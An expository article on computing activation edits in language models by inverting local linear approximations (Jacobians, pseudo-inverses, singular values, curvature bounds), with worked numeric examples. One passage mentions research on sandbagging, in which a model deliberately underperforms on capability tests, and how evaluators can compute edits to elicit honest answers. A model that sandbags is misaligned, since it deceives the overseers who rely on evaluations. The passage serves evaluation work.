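# Computing activation edits by inverting local linear approximations of a model

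## Activations, edits and Jacobians

A language model predicts the next word of a text by passing long lists of numbers through a stack of layers. The intermediate numbers are called activations, and anyone with access to the model's internals can change them while it runs. Researchers usually choose a change and then observe its effect on the output. Inversion instead starts from a desired output, approximates the rest of the model with a matrix, and solves for the change to the activation that should produce that output.

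The same mathematics is used to control robot arms. Engineers know where the hand should go and need to find the joint movements that take it there. If the arm has more joints than the task requires, there are infinitely many solutions, and a method from 1969 picks one by inverting a matrix of derivatives. In *Activation Flow*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) draw the parallel to language models, where the dimensions of an activation correspond to the joints. An activation has thousands of dimensions, while the output to be changed may be only a few numbers.

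### One prompt on its way through a model

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. Each is the initial value of that token position's *residual stream*, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe this picture in detail in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer of a transformer, the design behind current language models, has two parts. Attention moves information from one position to another, so that the position of "is" can receive what the model computed earlier about legs and webs. A small neural network called a multilayer perceptron then processes the result. Both parts add their output to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector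 and everything the layers have added so far. GPT-3 has 96 layers. The vector has a few hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. It has 3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model that Tan and colleagues use.

At the first layer, the vector above "is" encodes little more than the word "is". At later layers, it encodes concepts that the text doesn't mention. Anthropic's 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the concept "spider" becomes readable at intermediate layers on this prompt, although the word occurs in neither the question nor the answer. By the final layer, the vector at the last position contains what the model needs for its prediction.

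To get a prediction, the model multiplies the final vector by the *unembedding matrix*, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its *logit*, and here the token "8" gets the highest one. Most models rescale the vector just before this step, so even the map from the final vector to the logits is not purely linear. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so an edit that raises every logit by the same amount leaves every probability unchanged.

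### Activation edits and steering vectors

An *activation edit* changes the residual stream partway through this computation, and the remaining layers then run on the altered vector. The weights don't change, so the effect ends when the edit stops. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, contrast this with fine-tuning, which alters the weights, and prompting, which alters the input. They trace the idea to image generators, where researchers could change a face's expression by shifting the generator's internal code along one direction.

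In the spider prompt, for example, the Anthropic researchers replaced the "spider" component of the stream with an "ant" component and left the rest of the vector unchanged. The model's top prediction changed from "8" to "6". The edit affected the logits of "8" and "6" only through the later layers, which computed them from the edited vector.

A *steering vector* is a fixed vector added to the activations on many prompts to shift the model's behaviour. If h is the activation and s the steering vector, the edited activation is h + αs, where the number α sets the strength. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula in different notation. Edits in general can vary across layers, positions and contexts, as *RealControlBench* (2026) explains, so adding the same vector everywhere is a special case. Inversion can produce an edit for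 a single prompt or one vector to use on a whole batch of prompts.

### Two questions about an edit

Let h be the activation at some layer and position, and let F be the rest of the model's computation, from h to the outputs of interest. For multiple-choice questions, Tan and colleagues have F return four logits, one for each answer letter. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) have it return the whole final-layer vector, from which the model computes its next token.

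The forward question is what an edit d does to the output, in other words what F(h + d) is. Answering it is easy, if sometimes slow: make the edit and run the model. The inverse question fixes a *target change* in the output and asks which d brings it about. Here running the model is no direct help, since a model computes in one direction only, and trying out edits blindly in a space of 3,584 dimensions is hopeless. What makes the inverse question tractable is an approximation for small edits:

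F(h + d) ≈ F(h) + J d

The matrix J is the *Jacobian* of F at h, the matrix of first derivatives. It has one row for each output and one column for each number in the residual stream, and each entry is the rate at which its row's output changes as its column's number changes. For one of Tan and colleagues' questions on Qwen2.5-7B, J has 4 rows and 3,584 columns. J gives the best linear approximation of F near h, in the sense that the error shrinks faster than d as d shrinks.

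An invented miniature shows how the pieces fit. Suppose a model had a residual stream of three numbers, and consider only the logits of "8" and "6". Let the Jacobian at the current activation be:

| | first number | second number | third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| logit of "8" | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| logit of "6" | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Each row of the Jacobian corresponds to one output. The top row lists how sensitive the logit of "8" is to each number in the stream. This row is the gradient of that logit, the direction in which a small edit of a given length raises it the most. The columns correspond to the numbers in the stream, and each lists the effect of changing one number on every output. To first order, adding one unit to the first number raises the logit of "8" by 3 and the logit of "6" by 1, while adding to the third number changes neither.

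Suppose the logits are 10 for "8" and 9 for "6". If these are the only two tokens, softmax gives "8" a probability of about 73%. Swapping the two logits requires a change of −1 for "8" and +1 for "6". The edit (−0.5, 0.5, 0) produces this change, since the logit of "8" moves by 3 × (−0.5) + 1 × 0.5 = −1 and the logit of "6" moves by 1 × (−0.5) + 3 × 0.5 = +1. After the edit, "6" has a probability of about 73%.

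But the edit (−0.5, 0.5, 7) has the same effect, because the third column is zero. The inverse question therefore has many answers, and in a real model it has far more. Four logits give four equations for 3,584 unknowns, so if those equations are independent, 3,580 directions remain free. Choosing one edit requires a rule, and the obvious rule is to take the shortest, which can be computed with a matrix called the pseudo-inverse.

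The Jacobian J also depends on the activation h at which it is computed, so it changes from prompt to prompt. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the effect of a fixed steering vector depends on the hidden state and on the computation that follows. To first order, this is because adding αs to h changes the output by αJs, which varies with J even when s is fixed.

This local linearity is distinct from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode concepts such as sentiment or truthfulness as directions in activation space, so that one direction has roughly the same meaning across many prompts. Ostermann and colleagues rely on a weak version of that hypothesis to explain why steering vectors work. Using the Jacobian requires a much weaker assumption, because any smooth function is approximately linear near a given point, however the model encodes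 its concepts. But a derivative computed at one activation is not guaranteed to hold for another prompt. Whether one Jacobian can be used for many prompts, and how large an edit can be before the linear approximation becomes inaccurate, are empirical questions.

### Directions and stretch factors

Rows and columns describe the Jacobian number by number, which is not always the most useful view, since the individual numbers in the residual stream have no privileged status. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, rotate the matrices that interact with it to match, and get the same behaviour. The *singular value decomposition* avoids this arbitrariness. It rewrites the matrix in terms of directions that come from the matrix itself:

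J = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

The v's are mutually perpendicular unit vectors in the residual stream, and the u's are mutually perpendicular unit vectors in the output space. The numbers σ are the singular values, listed in decreasing order. Moving the activation one unit along v₁ moves the output σ₁ units along u₁, to first order, and the same holds for every other pair. Any edit is a weighted sum of the v's plus a component that J maps to zero, so its first-order effect is the same weighted sum of the u's, with each term multiplied by its σ.

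In the miniature, the stretch factors are 4 and 2. The factor 4 goes with an edit that adds equal amounts to the first and second numbers. This raises both logits equally, so the softmax probabilities don't change. The factor 2 goes with an edit that adds to one number and subtracts the same amount from the other, which pushes the two logits apart. The edit that swapped "8" and "6" lies exactly along this direction. The logits therefore respond most strongly to an edit that has no effect on the probabilities, and the useful change requires an edit twice as long. Moving one logit down by 1 and the other up by 1 takes an edit of length about 0.71, while raising both by 1 takes about 0.35.

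In general, changing the output by one unit along an output direction u takes an edit of length 1/σ along its partner v, so a larger stretch factor σ means a shorter edit. When σ is close to zero, the edit d becomes very large, and the approximation becomes unreliable because it assumes that d is small.

### The usual ways to find a direction

Most work on steering never inverts anything. Two other methods supply most of the vectors that later comparisons involve.

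A *difference of means* is the average activation over samples that show a concept, minus the average over samples that lack or oppose it. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses 50 samples of each kind in its experiments.

An *optimized vector* is found by gradient descent. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) started from random numbers, added the vector to the hidden states of a frozen GPT-2, and adjusted it to make a chosen sentence as likely as possible. The loss is computed from the model's output, and its gradient is propagated back to the residual stream. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) notes that this gradient can move the vector in any direction.

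### Reasons to compute an edit instead

One reason to compute edits by inverting a linear approximation is to test an explanation of the model, rather than to control it. Hernandez and colleagues suspected that, for many relations, a single matrix plus a constant vector describes well how a model gets from a subject such as "Miles Davis" to an attribute such as "trumpet". Even if such a matrix predicts the model's answers, it might capture only a correlation in the activations that the model never uses. Inverting the matrix gives a sharper test. It yields a specific change to the activation of "Miles Davis" that should make the model answer "guitar" if the explanation is right, and one can make that change and check the answer. A difference of means can't test the explanation in the same way, because it is computed from recorded activations and involves no claim about how the later layers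 compute.

The other reason, a practical one, is that a difference of means requires activations recorded while the model shows the wanted behaviour, and sometimes there are none. Tan and colleagues study sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. An evaluator may have the full answer key but no run in which the model answers honestly, so there is nothing to average. The evaluator can still use the correct answers to write down target logits, then use those and a Jacobian to solve for the activation change.

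Optimization by gradient descent also needs only a target, so it avoids the same obstacle. The best reason to use the Jacobian instead is probably that its singular values show how far the activation must move for each part of the target change. Whoever computes the edit can then drop the parts that require moving it too far.

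## How the linear approximation is estimated and how far it holds

Researchers use the phrase "linear approximation" for at least four different matrices, and a function of a single number is enough to tell them apart. Swish, which Qwen 3 models use in their multilayer perceptrons, multiplies x by a *gate*, a number between 0 and 1 that itself depends on x:

Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(x), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

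At x = −2 the gate is 0.12 and the output is −0.24. At x = 1 the gate and the output are both 0.73. Here are four slopes one could compute from these two points:

| Construction | Slope | What it gets right |
|---|---|---|
| derivative at −2 | −0.09 | the effect of a small change at −2 |
| average of the derivatives at −2 and 1 | 0.42 | the average effect of the same small change at both points |
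| "detached" slope at −2, with the gate frozen at 0.12 | 0.12 | the output at −2, since 0.12 × (−2) = −0.24 |
| line fitted through the two outputs | 0.32 | the outputs at both points, once a constant is added |

At x = −2, the derivative and the detached slope have opposite signs. Raising x from −2 to −1.9 lowers the output by about 0.009, as the derivative predicts, while the detached slope predicts a rise of 0.012.

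In a language model, the same constructions give matrices instead of slopes. Only the Jacobian at the current activation is guaranteed to approximate the effect of small edits to that activation. The others take less compute to reuse, or are exact for something other than small edits.

### What a Jacobian costs

Deep-learning software can multiply by J without writing J out. Forward-mode differentiation takes an edit d and returns Jd, a *Jacobian-vector product*. Backward-mode differentiation, the kind used in training, takes a weighting w of the outputs and returns wᵀJ. In the miniature with the logits of "8" and "6", a forward product with the edit (−0.5, 0.5, 0) returns the changes (−1, 1). A backward product that weights only the logit of "8" returns that logit's row of J, (3, 1, 0). Each product takes roughly as much compute as a few ordinary runs of the model.

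The computation needed for the whole matrix therefore depends on how many outputs matter. Tan and colleagues need four logits, so four backward passes give them all of J. The Jacobian of the entire final-layer vector requires one backward pass per entry, or 4,096 passes in Llama 3.1 8B. Forward products don't reduce the number of passes, because that matrix has as many columns as rows.

The pseudocode in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* follows this method. It uses one backward pass per output dimension, and each pass gives one row of the Jacobian for every earlier layer. Anthropic's researchers ran it on a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each. For a model as wide as Llama 3.1 8B, that would take about four million backward passes, though many can run in parallel.

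In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden reports that computing a full set of detached matrices for an eight-token prompt takes only about 10 seconds with a 3-billion-parameter model and 20 seconds with a 14-billion-parameter one. Lanczos iteration is faster because it finds the largest singular values and their directions from matrix-vector products alone, which is enough to build an inverse that keeps only the strongest directions. Golden used it to extract the top 16 singular vectors for prompts of up to 100 tokens in Gemma 3 4B.

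### Averages and fitted maps

Averaging Jacobians over many prompts gives one matrix that can be stored and reused, as in the "Jacobian lens" built by Anthropic's researchers. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that the average of the gradients is the gradient of the average, so the averaged vector for a token is exactly the steepest first-order direction on average across contexts. But averaging can hide differences between prompts. If an edit raised a logit by 1 on half the prompts and lowered it by 1 on the rest, the averaged Jacobian would show no effect.

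How much this matters depends on how similar the individual Jacobians are. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) find strong correlations between Jacobians taken at different activations, though only for one layer at a time. They then use the Jacobian at the mean activation, which isn't the same as the mean Jacobian. For Swish, for example, the derivatives at −2 and 1 average 0.42, but the derivative at the midpoint, −0.5, is 0.26.

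Jacobians computed through all the remaining layers can differ considerably between prompts. Anthropic's researchers found that the Jacobians were sometimes heavy-tailed, with a few far larger than the rest, so they also tried medians and outlier filters, but these changed the results little. Ten prompts were enough to beat two rival methods at recovering concepts the model was using but hadn't written, and more prompts brought modest gains.

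One of those alternatives was the *tuned lens*, a matrix plus a constant vector, trained to predict the model's final output from a middle-layer activation. It predicts the output better than the averaged Jacobian at every depth, but its directions are worse for editing. On questions with an unstated intermediate step, deleting the averaged Jacobian's direction for that step disturbed the output about twice as much as deleting the tuned lens's direction. In the early layers, the fitted matrix was close to the identity, and nearly all of the improvement in prediction came from the constant, which doesn't depend on the activation.

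A fitted map can predict an output from anything that correlates with it, whether or not the later layers use it. There is, however, a special case in which fitting and differentiating agree. Suppose the activations x follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and the output g is a smooth function of x alone. Stein's lemma then says:

average of ∇g(x) = Σ⁻¹ · average of g(x)(x − μ)

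The left side is an averaged gradient, and the right side is the least-squares regression slope. The two can differ because real activations aren't Gaussian and the output also depends on other token positions.

### Freezing the gates

Most operations in a transformer have the form A(x) · x, where A(x) is a matrix that depends on the input x. Golden's detached Jacobian method runs the model, records every A(x), and treats these matrices as constants when differentiating, so the remaining computation is linear.

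There are three kinds of operation to freeze. Normalization divides a vector by a measure of its size, and Golden holds that divisor at its recorded value. In the gated perceptrons the gate stays fixed while the number it multiplies remains free. In attention, the weights that determine how much each position takes from the others stay fixed, and only the content they carry can vary. None of this changes the model's output, since it affects only how the software computes derivatives. The result is one matrix per input token, and the final vector y is the sum of each matrix times its token's initial vector:

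y = J₀⁺x₀ + J₁⁺x₁ + … + Jₖ⁺xₖ

The equation holds with a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in double-precision arithmetic. An earlier version of the paper, Golden's *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), reports errors of about 10⁻⁶ in single precision and 10⁻³ in half precision, so the remaining discrepancy is rounding. Ordinary Jacobians give large errors in the same equation because they describe changes in the output rather than the output itself. For example, multiplying the derivative of Swish at −2 by −2 gives +0.18, whereas Swish(−2) is −0.24.

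Golden also measured how many directions these matrices effectively use, using the *stable rank*, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. A matrix with one nonzero singular value has a stable rank of 1, and the miniature, with stretch factors 4 and 2, has a stable rank of 1.25. Over 100 short phrases, the stable rank of the matrix for the first token averaged 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. One direction dominates, but the other singular values aren't necessarily zero, since a singular value one tenth of the largest adds only 0.01 to the stable rank.

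Golden also tested the matrix as a steering tool. Golden computed it at an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to the token vectors of an unrelated phrase, and blended the result into that phrase's activation. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Llama 3.1 8B described a "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" hiking trail in the Grand Canyon, and Gemma 3 12B produced a Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge".

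These are three pilot examples with no success rate, and they don't test an inverse because the method applies the matrix forwards. The exact reproduction explains little of these results, since it holds only for the phrase the matrix was computed from. A matrix dominated by one direction sends most inputs to roughly the same place, which is probably why unrelated phrases all end up at the bridge.

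For computing edits the detached Jacobian has a more basic problem. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, write out what a small edit d does to a gated perceptron. The perceptron computes W_out(φ(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h), where φ is a function such as Swish and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. To first order, its output changes by

W_out[ φ(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up d + (φ′(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h) ⊙ W_gate d ]

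The W_up d term is the edit's effect with the gates held fixed. The W_gate d term is the effect of the edit changing the gates. The detached Jacobian omits this second term, along with any change in the attention weights. Making the edit smaller doesn't reduce the relative error, because the missing term shrinks in proportion to d, at the same rate as the effect being predicted.

Golden states that the matrix is accurate only at its own operating point and would be "extremely different" a short distance away. The paper argues that this matters little for its purpose, since a model's inputs are tokens from a fixed list and never points between them. That argument doesn't cover activation edits, which can move an activation to any point.

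Freezing isn't always harmful. When Anthropic's researchers held only the attention weights fixed while computing their averaged Jacobian, deleting the resulting directions sometimes had a larger effect than deleting those computed without freezing. Shifts in attention may vary so much between prompts that they mostly add noise to the average.

### The error in a long edit

Even the correct Jacobian is only good for small edits. Taylor's theorem puts a limit on the error, which is the difference between the true change and Jd:

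‖error‖ ≤ ½ M ‖d‖²

M is the maximum curvature (the rate at which the Jacobian changes) along the straight line from h to h + d. Doubling the edit doubles the predicted effect and quadruples the error bound.

The error can be especially large in weak directions, because a change of size c takes an edit of length c/σ. The error can then reach ½Mc²/σ², or Mc/(2σ²) relative to the intended change. In the miniature example, going from the direction with stretch factor 4 to the one with stretch factor 2 makes the worst-case relative error four times as large for the same size of target change.

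Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, build a method around this bound, although the step they take isn't a free edit to an activation. They begin by fine-tuning small add-on weight changes, called LoRA adapters, one for each behaviour they want. The adapters' strengths form a short list of numbers s, with s = 0 for the original model. Differentiating a layer's activation with respect to s gives a Jacobian whose columns show how a weak dose of each adapter would shift that activation. Averaged over prompts, each column becomes a steering vector. Their version of the bound is

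‖r(s)‖ ≤ ½ (Σᵢ sup ‖Hᵢ‖) ‖s‖²

where r is the error in the activation, Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of its i-th entry, and "sup" takes the largest value between 0 and s. They also bound the error that comes from replacing each prompt's Jacobian with the average. The mean squared difference is at most L²Q²/2, where L is the greatest distance between any two activations in the data and Q limits how fast the Jacobian changes as the activation and the strengths vary. Since Q is itself bounded by second derivatives, reducing curvature helps with long steps and with reuse across prompts at the same time.

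They tested this by adding correction terms to the combined adapters and tuning them to keep estimates of the curvature low. The tests covered three behaviours (elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language), alone and in combination, on three small models. With the corrections, the steering vectors produced the wanted behaviour 46.4% of the time, compared with 42.6% without them and 30.3% for the best competing steering method. The corrections added 9.3 percentage points on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but only 1.8 on Mistral 7B and 0.2 on Gemma 4 E2B. They were also trained to make the adapters combine well, so even the gain on Qwen can't be attributed to lower curvature alone.

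The bound for s limits only the error in the activation at the steered layer, and later layers add curvature of their own. Bounding the error of an edit computed by inversion requires M for the rest of the model, which can't be found from derivatives at h because the curvature may be greater further along the line. In practice it is easier to make the edit, run the model, and compare the actual change with Jd. If halving the edit cuts the discrepancy to about a quarter, the second-order term explains most of it. If the discrepancy falls only by half, the Jacobian is probably wrong for that activation.

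### Normalization and scale

Some of the curvature comes from the model's final normalization, which *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes as N(z) = Γz/r(z), where r(z) is the overall size of the vector z and Γ rescales its entries by fixed amounts. Doubling z also doubles r(z), so the output stays the same. The derivative along z is therefore zero, and the derivatives in all other directions shrink as z gets longer.

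Dividing z = (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives the normalized vector (0.6, 0.8). If we add the edit (4, −3), which is at right angles to z, before normalizing, the linear approximation around z predicts (1.4, 0.2), but the true result is (0.99, 0.14). No entry of a normalized vector can exceed 1, but the linear prediction keeps growing as this edit is scaled up, so the approximation must fail once the edit is large enough.

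In the middle of the model, changing the scale of the residual stream does affect later computation. Each attention or perceptron block normalizes its own copy of the stream and adds its output to the original. If an edit doubles the whole stream, the next block receives the same normalized input as before and adds the same vector, but that vector is now half as large relative to the stream.

When an averaged Jacobian translates an activation into logits, the normalization divisor r is the same for every token. Leaving it out therefore preserves the tokens' ranking but changes their probabilities.

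### Basins around natural activations

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, October 2026) measured how a model's response varies well beyond the immediate neighbourhood of an activation, using four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers, from the interpretability company Goodfire and several universities, took an activation x from ordinary text and rotated it towards another direction u and on through a full circle, keeping its length constant. They passed every point on the circle through a block of layers and recorded how fast the output moved per unit of angle. They used a circle because straight lines had worked poorly in early trials. Activations become very long towards the far ends of a line, and in models that normalize each layer's update, the layers then do little more than add a constant vector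 to them.

At the starting point, this speed equals the length of x times the length of Ju, where J is the block's Jacobian. The experiment therefore measures how much the block stretches small changes in a given direction, and how that stretch varies as the activation moves away from the starting point.

The speed was low around natural activations and peaked at about 90° on either side. On circles drawn through two natural activations, each activation sat in its own slow region, or *basin*, with a barrier of higher speed between them. To test whether this was specific to real text, the researchers made synthetic activations with matching statistics. These also sat in slow regions, and the speed through a single layer didn't distinguish them from natural ones. But over several layers, pairs of synthetic activations generally shared one basin. Barrier height alone separated natural pairs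 from synthetic pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The basins can also be used to choose the steering strength. Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B from English towards Chinese, choosing the strength for each activation so that the activation landed at the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. On web text, the model's top prediction was then Chinese 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength and 82.4% for the best possible strength in each case. On Wikipedia text, the advantage over a fixed strength was only about one percentage point.

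If this picture is right, the output barely changes as an edit grows within a basin, then changes sharply when the edit crosses the barrier into the next one. A Jacobian measured at a natural activation is measured where the response is flat, so its entries are small and inverting it produces a long edit. That edit may cross into the next basin and change the output by much more than intended. The response is flat there too, so pushing further achieves little. Hernandez and colleagues ran into a related problem when their Jacobians underestimated the slope and they had to scale them up.

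How serious this is for inversion depends on the direction of the edit. The basic speed profiles use random directions u, and the average of ‖Ju‖² over random directions is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, that average can be small even if a few singular values are large. Edits along the corresponding directions can be short enough to stay inside the basin.

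## Transpose, inverse and pseudo-inverse

Suppose the residual stream has three numbers, two outputs matter, and the Jacobian J is:

| | first number | second number | third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| output 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| output 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The target change is y = (0, 1), which raises output 2 by 1 and leaves output 1 unchanged. J has no ordinary inverse because it isn't square, but it gives three natural directions for an edit. The transpose gives the steepest ascent towards the target, the leading singular vector gives the largest effect regardless of the target, and the pseudo-inverse gives the shortest edit that produces exactly the target change.

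### Steepest ascent

The transpose Jᵀ turns the rows of J into columns. The product Jᵀy is the sum of the outputs' gradients, each weighted by that output's entry in y. Here it is 0 × (2, 0, 0) + 1 × (1, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 0), the gradient of output 2. An edit d changes the y-weighted sum of the outputs by yᵀJd, which is the dot product of Jᵀy with d, so among edits of a given length, one in the direction of Jᵀy raises that sum the most.

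The edit (1, 1, 0) raises output 2 by 2, but also raises output 1 by 2. The zero in y gives output 1 no weight in the sum, and nothing in the calculation prevents output 1 from changing.

Shrinking the step helps a little. Buss (2009), in *Introduction to Inverse Kinematics with Jacobian Transpose, Pseudoinverse and Damped Least Squares*, chooses the multiple of Jᵀy whose predicted effect is closest to y. In the example, that multiple is one quarter. The resulting edit, (0.25, 0.25, 0), moves both outputs by 0.5, which cuts the distance to the target from 1 to about 0.71.

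We can then repeat the step on the remaining error. Output 1 is now 0.5 too high and output 2 is 0.5 too low, so the same rule adds (−0.25, 0.25, 0). The total edit is (0, 0.5, 0), which raises output 2 by 0.5 and leaves output 1 unchanged. Each further pair of steps halves the remaining error, and the edit approaches (0, 1, 0).

Tan and colleagues point out that gradient descent on the squared error in the logits uses Jᵀ at every step, while their own method uses a form of inverse. If J stays fixed and the search starts from zero, the two methods reach the same edit. In a real model J changes along the way, so they can reach different edits.

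### The largest effect

The leading singular vector v₁ is the direction in which an edit of a given length changes the outputs the most, regardless of which way they move. In the example, v₁ points along (1, 0.24, 0), with a stretch factor of about 2.29. An edit of (1, 0.24, 0) raises output 1 by 2 and output 2 by 1.24, so most of the effect falls on output 1, which should have stayed fixed.

This is not specific to these numbers, because v₁ depends only on J and not on the target. v₁ can still carry information about the prompt. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden found that the top singular vectors of the detached Jacobian decode to words such as "Bridge", "highway" and "exit". Such a direction can help show what a model is sensitive to, or steer it without a specific target.

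### The shortest edit that hits the target

The pseudo-inverse J⁺ starts from the target. Any edit d splits into two perpendicular parts. One is a combination of the rows of J, which we can write as Jᵀw for some list of weights w. The other, n, is perpendicular to every row, so Jn = 0. The part n makes the edit longer and does nothing to the outputs, so the shortest edit has none of it. That leaves d = Jᵀw, and hitting the target requires

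JJᵀw = y

If the rows of J are independent, JJᵀ is invertible. The reason is that wᵀJJᵀw equals the squared length of Jᵀw, which is zero only when every weight is zero. Solving for w and substituting gives

d = J⁺y = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹y

The lecture notes *Linear least squares* derive the same formula this way and also with Lagrange multipliers, the standard tool for minimizing one quantity while holding another fixed. To minimize ‖d‖² subject to Jd = y, d must again be a combination of the rows of J.

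In the example, JJᵀ has rows (4, 2) and (2, 2), and the weights come out as w = (−0.5, 1). The edit is therefore the gradient of output 2 minus half the gradient of output 1:

(1, 1, 0) − 0.5 × (2, 0, 0) = (0, 1, 0)

It raises output 2 by 1 and leaves output 1 unchanged. The off-diagonal 2 in JJᵀ is the dot product of the two gradients, which measures how much a step along one gradient moves the other output. Inverting JJᵀ corrects for that overlap.

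The calculation takes little compute when there are few outputs. For one of Tan and colleagues' four-choice questions, JJᵀ is only a 4 × 4 matrix.

The table below rescales all three edits so that each raises output 2 by 1.

| Direction | Edit | Length | Change in output 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| transpose | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.71 | +1 |
| leading singular vector | (0.81, 0.19, 0) | 0.83 | +1.62 |
| pseudo-inverse | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

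The "shortest" edit is the shortest one that satisfies both conditions. It is still the longest of the three edits because keeping output 1 unchanged requires extra length.

Singular values show where that length comes from. In terms of the directions from the singular value decomposition,

Jᵀy = Σ σᵢ(uᵢ·y)vᵢ and J⁺y = Σ (1/σᵢ)(uᵢ·y)vᵢ

The transpose multiplies by each stretch factor, while the pseudo-inverse divides by it. In the example, the transpose edit (1, 1, 0) moves 1.20 units along the strong direction v₁ and 0.74 along the weak direction v₂. The pseudo-inverse edit moves 0.23 along v₁ and 0.97 along v₂, relying on the weak direction because moving along it separates the two outputs.

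The second formula, with the sum restricted to nonzero singular values, also defines J⁺ when the rows of J are not independent. In that case, no edit can produce some targets. For example, if both rows were (1, 1, 0), every edit would change the two outputs by the same amount, so no edit could raise only one of them. As Buss explains, the pseudo-inverse then gives the shortest edit among those that come closest to the target. For y = (0, 1), that edit is (0.25, 0.25, 0), which raises both outputs by 0.5.

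### When there is only one target

If we drop the condition on output 1 and require only that output 2 rise by 1, the Jacobian shrinks to a single row, (1, 1, 0), and the shortest edit is (0.5, 0.5, 0). This is the rescaled transpose edit from the table.

The same holds for any single output. Let its gradient be g and let the target y be one number. Then JJᵀ is just ‖g‖², and

J⁺y = (y/‖g‖²) g

The pseudo-inverse is a rescaled gradient. One can also prove this without the formula. An edit d that meets the target satisfies g·d = y, and the size of a dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, so |y| ≤ ‖g‖‖d‖. Any such edit therefore has length at least |y|/‖g‖, and has exactly that length only if it lies along g.

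When the goal is to raise one logit, or the gap between two logits, the pseudo-inverse gives the same direction as the gradient. Inversion only sets the step size, which can also be tuned directly. An experiment that compared the two methods on such a goal would therefore only compare step sizes.

*DIAL* (2026), a method for setting how closely a model adheres to an instruction, uses the scalar case, so it has no matrix to invert. A small trained add-on predicts a unit direction u and a threshold τ from the current activation h and its context. If u·h is below τ, the projection adds (τ − u·h)u to h, which is the shortest step that reaches the threshold. Otherwise it leaves h unchanged. The method then blends the result with a copy rescaled to the original length of h, and the blend can fall below the threshold again.

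With several outputs, the transpose and the pseudo-inverse usually give edits in different directions. The directions agree only when the target y is an eigenvector of JJᵀ, as in the earlier example with the logits of "8" and "6". For the target (−1, 1), the transpose gives (−2, 2, 0), and the pseudo-inverse gives the edit that swapped the logits, (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which is a quarter as large.

### Another measure of cost

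The scalar result also depends on measuring an edit by its ordinary length. Rotating the residual stream doesn't affect that length, but stretching some of its coordinates does, and nothing in the mathematics makes ordinary length the right cost for a language model. Suppose instead that an edit costs dᵀMd, where M is a symmetric matrix that assigns every nonzero edit a positive cost. Minimizing this cost gives Md = Jᵀλ for some list of multipliers λ, and the condition Jd = y then fixes λ:

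d = M⁻¹Jᵀ(JM⁻¹Jᵀ)⁻¹y

When M is the identity matrix, this is the pseudo-inverse again. With a single output, the edit is a multiple of M⁻¹g, which generally points in a different direction from g. If squared movement in the first number is weighted four times as heavily as in the others, the smallest edit under this weighting that raises output 2 by 1 changes from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0.2, 0.8, 0). Output 1 then rises by 0.4 instead of 1. As the weight on the first number grows, the edit approaches (0, 1, 0), which is also the edit found by holding output 1 fixed.

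*FishBack* (2026) applies this idea to language models. It seeks an edit d that changes a single concept score, with gradient q, while changing the model's next-token probabilities as little as possible. It measures the change in probabilities by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For small edits, this divergence has approximately the form dᵀMd. The resulting edit is proportional to M⁻¹q, so it leans towards directions that raise the score with little effect on the predictions.

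### The null space

The *null space* of J is the set of all edits that leave the chosen outputs unchanged to first order. In the example, the third number is free, so the null space consists of every multiple of (0, 0, 1). The Stanford University lecture *Least-norm solutions of underdetermined equations* gives the general rule that all solutions can be found by adding each vector in the null space to any one solution.

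A formula for the null space follows from the pseudo-inverse. The matrix I − J⁺J, where I is the identity, removes from any vector z the part that affects the outputs. Every edit that hits the target therefore has the form

d = J⁺y + (I − J⁺J)z

In the example, I − J⁺J sets the first two numbers to zero and keeps the third, so z = (5, −2, 7) becomes (0, 0, 7).

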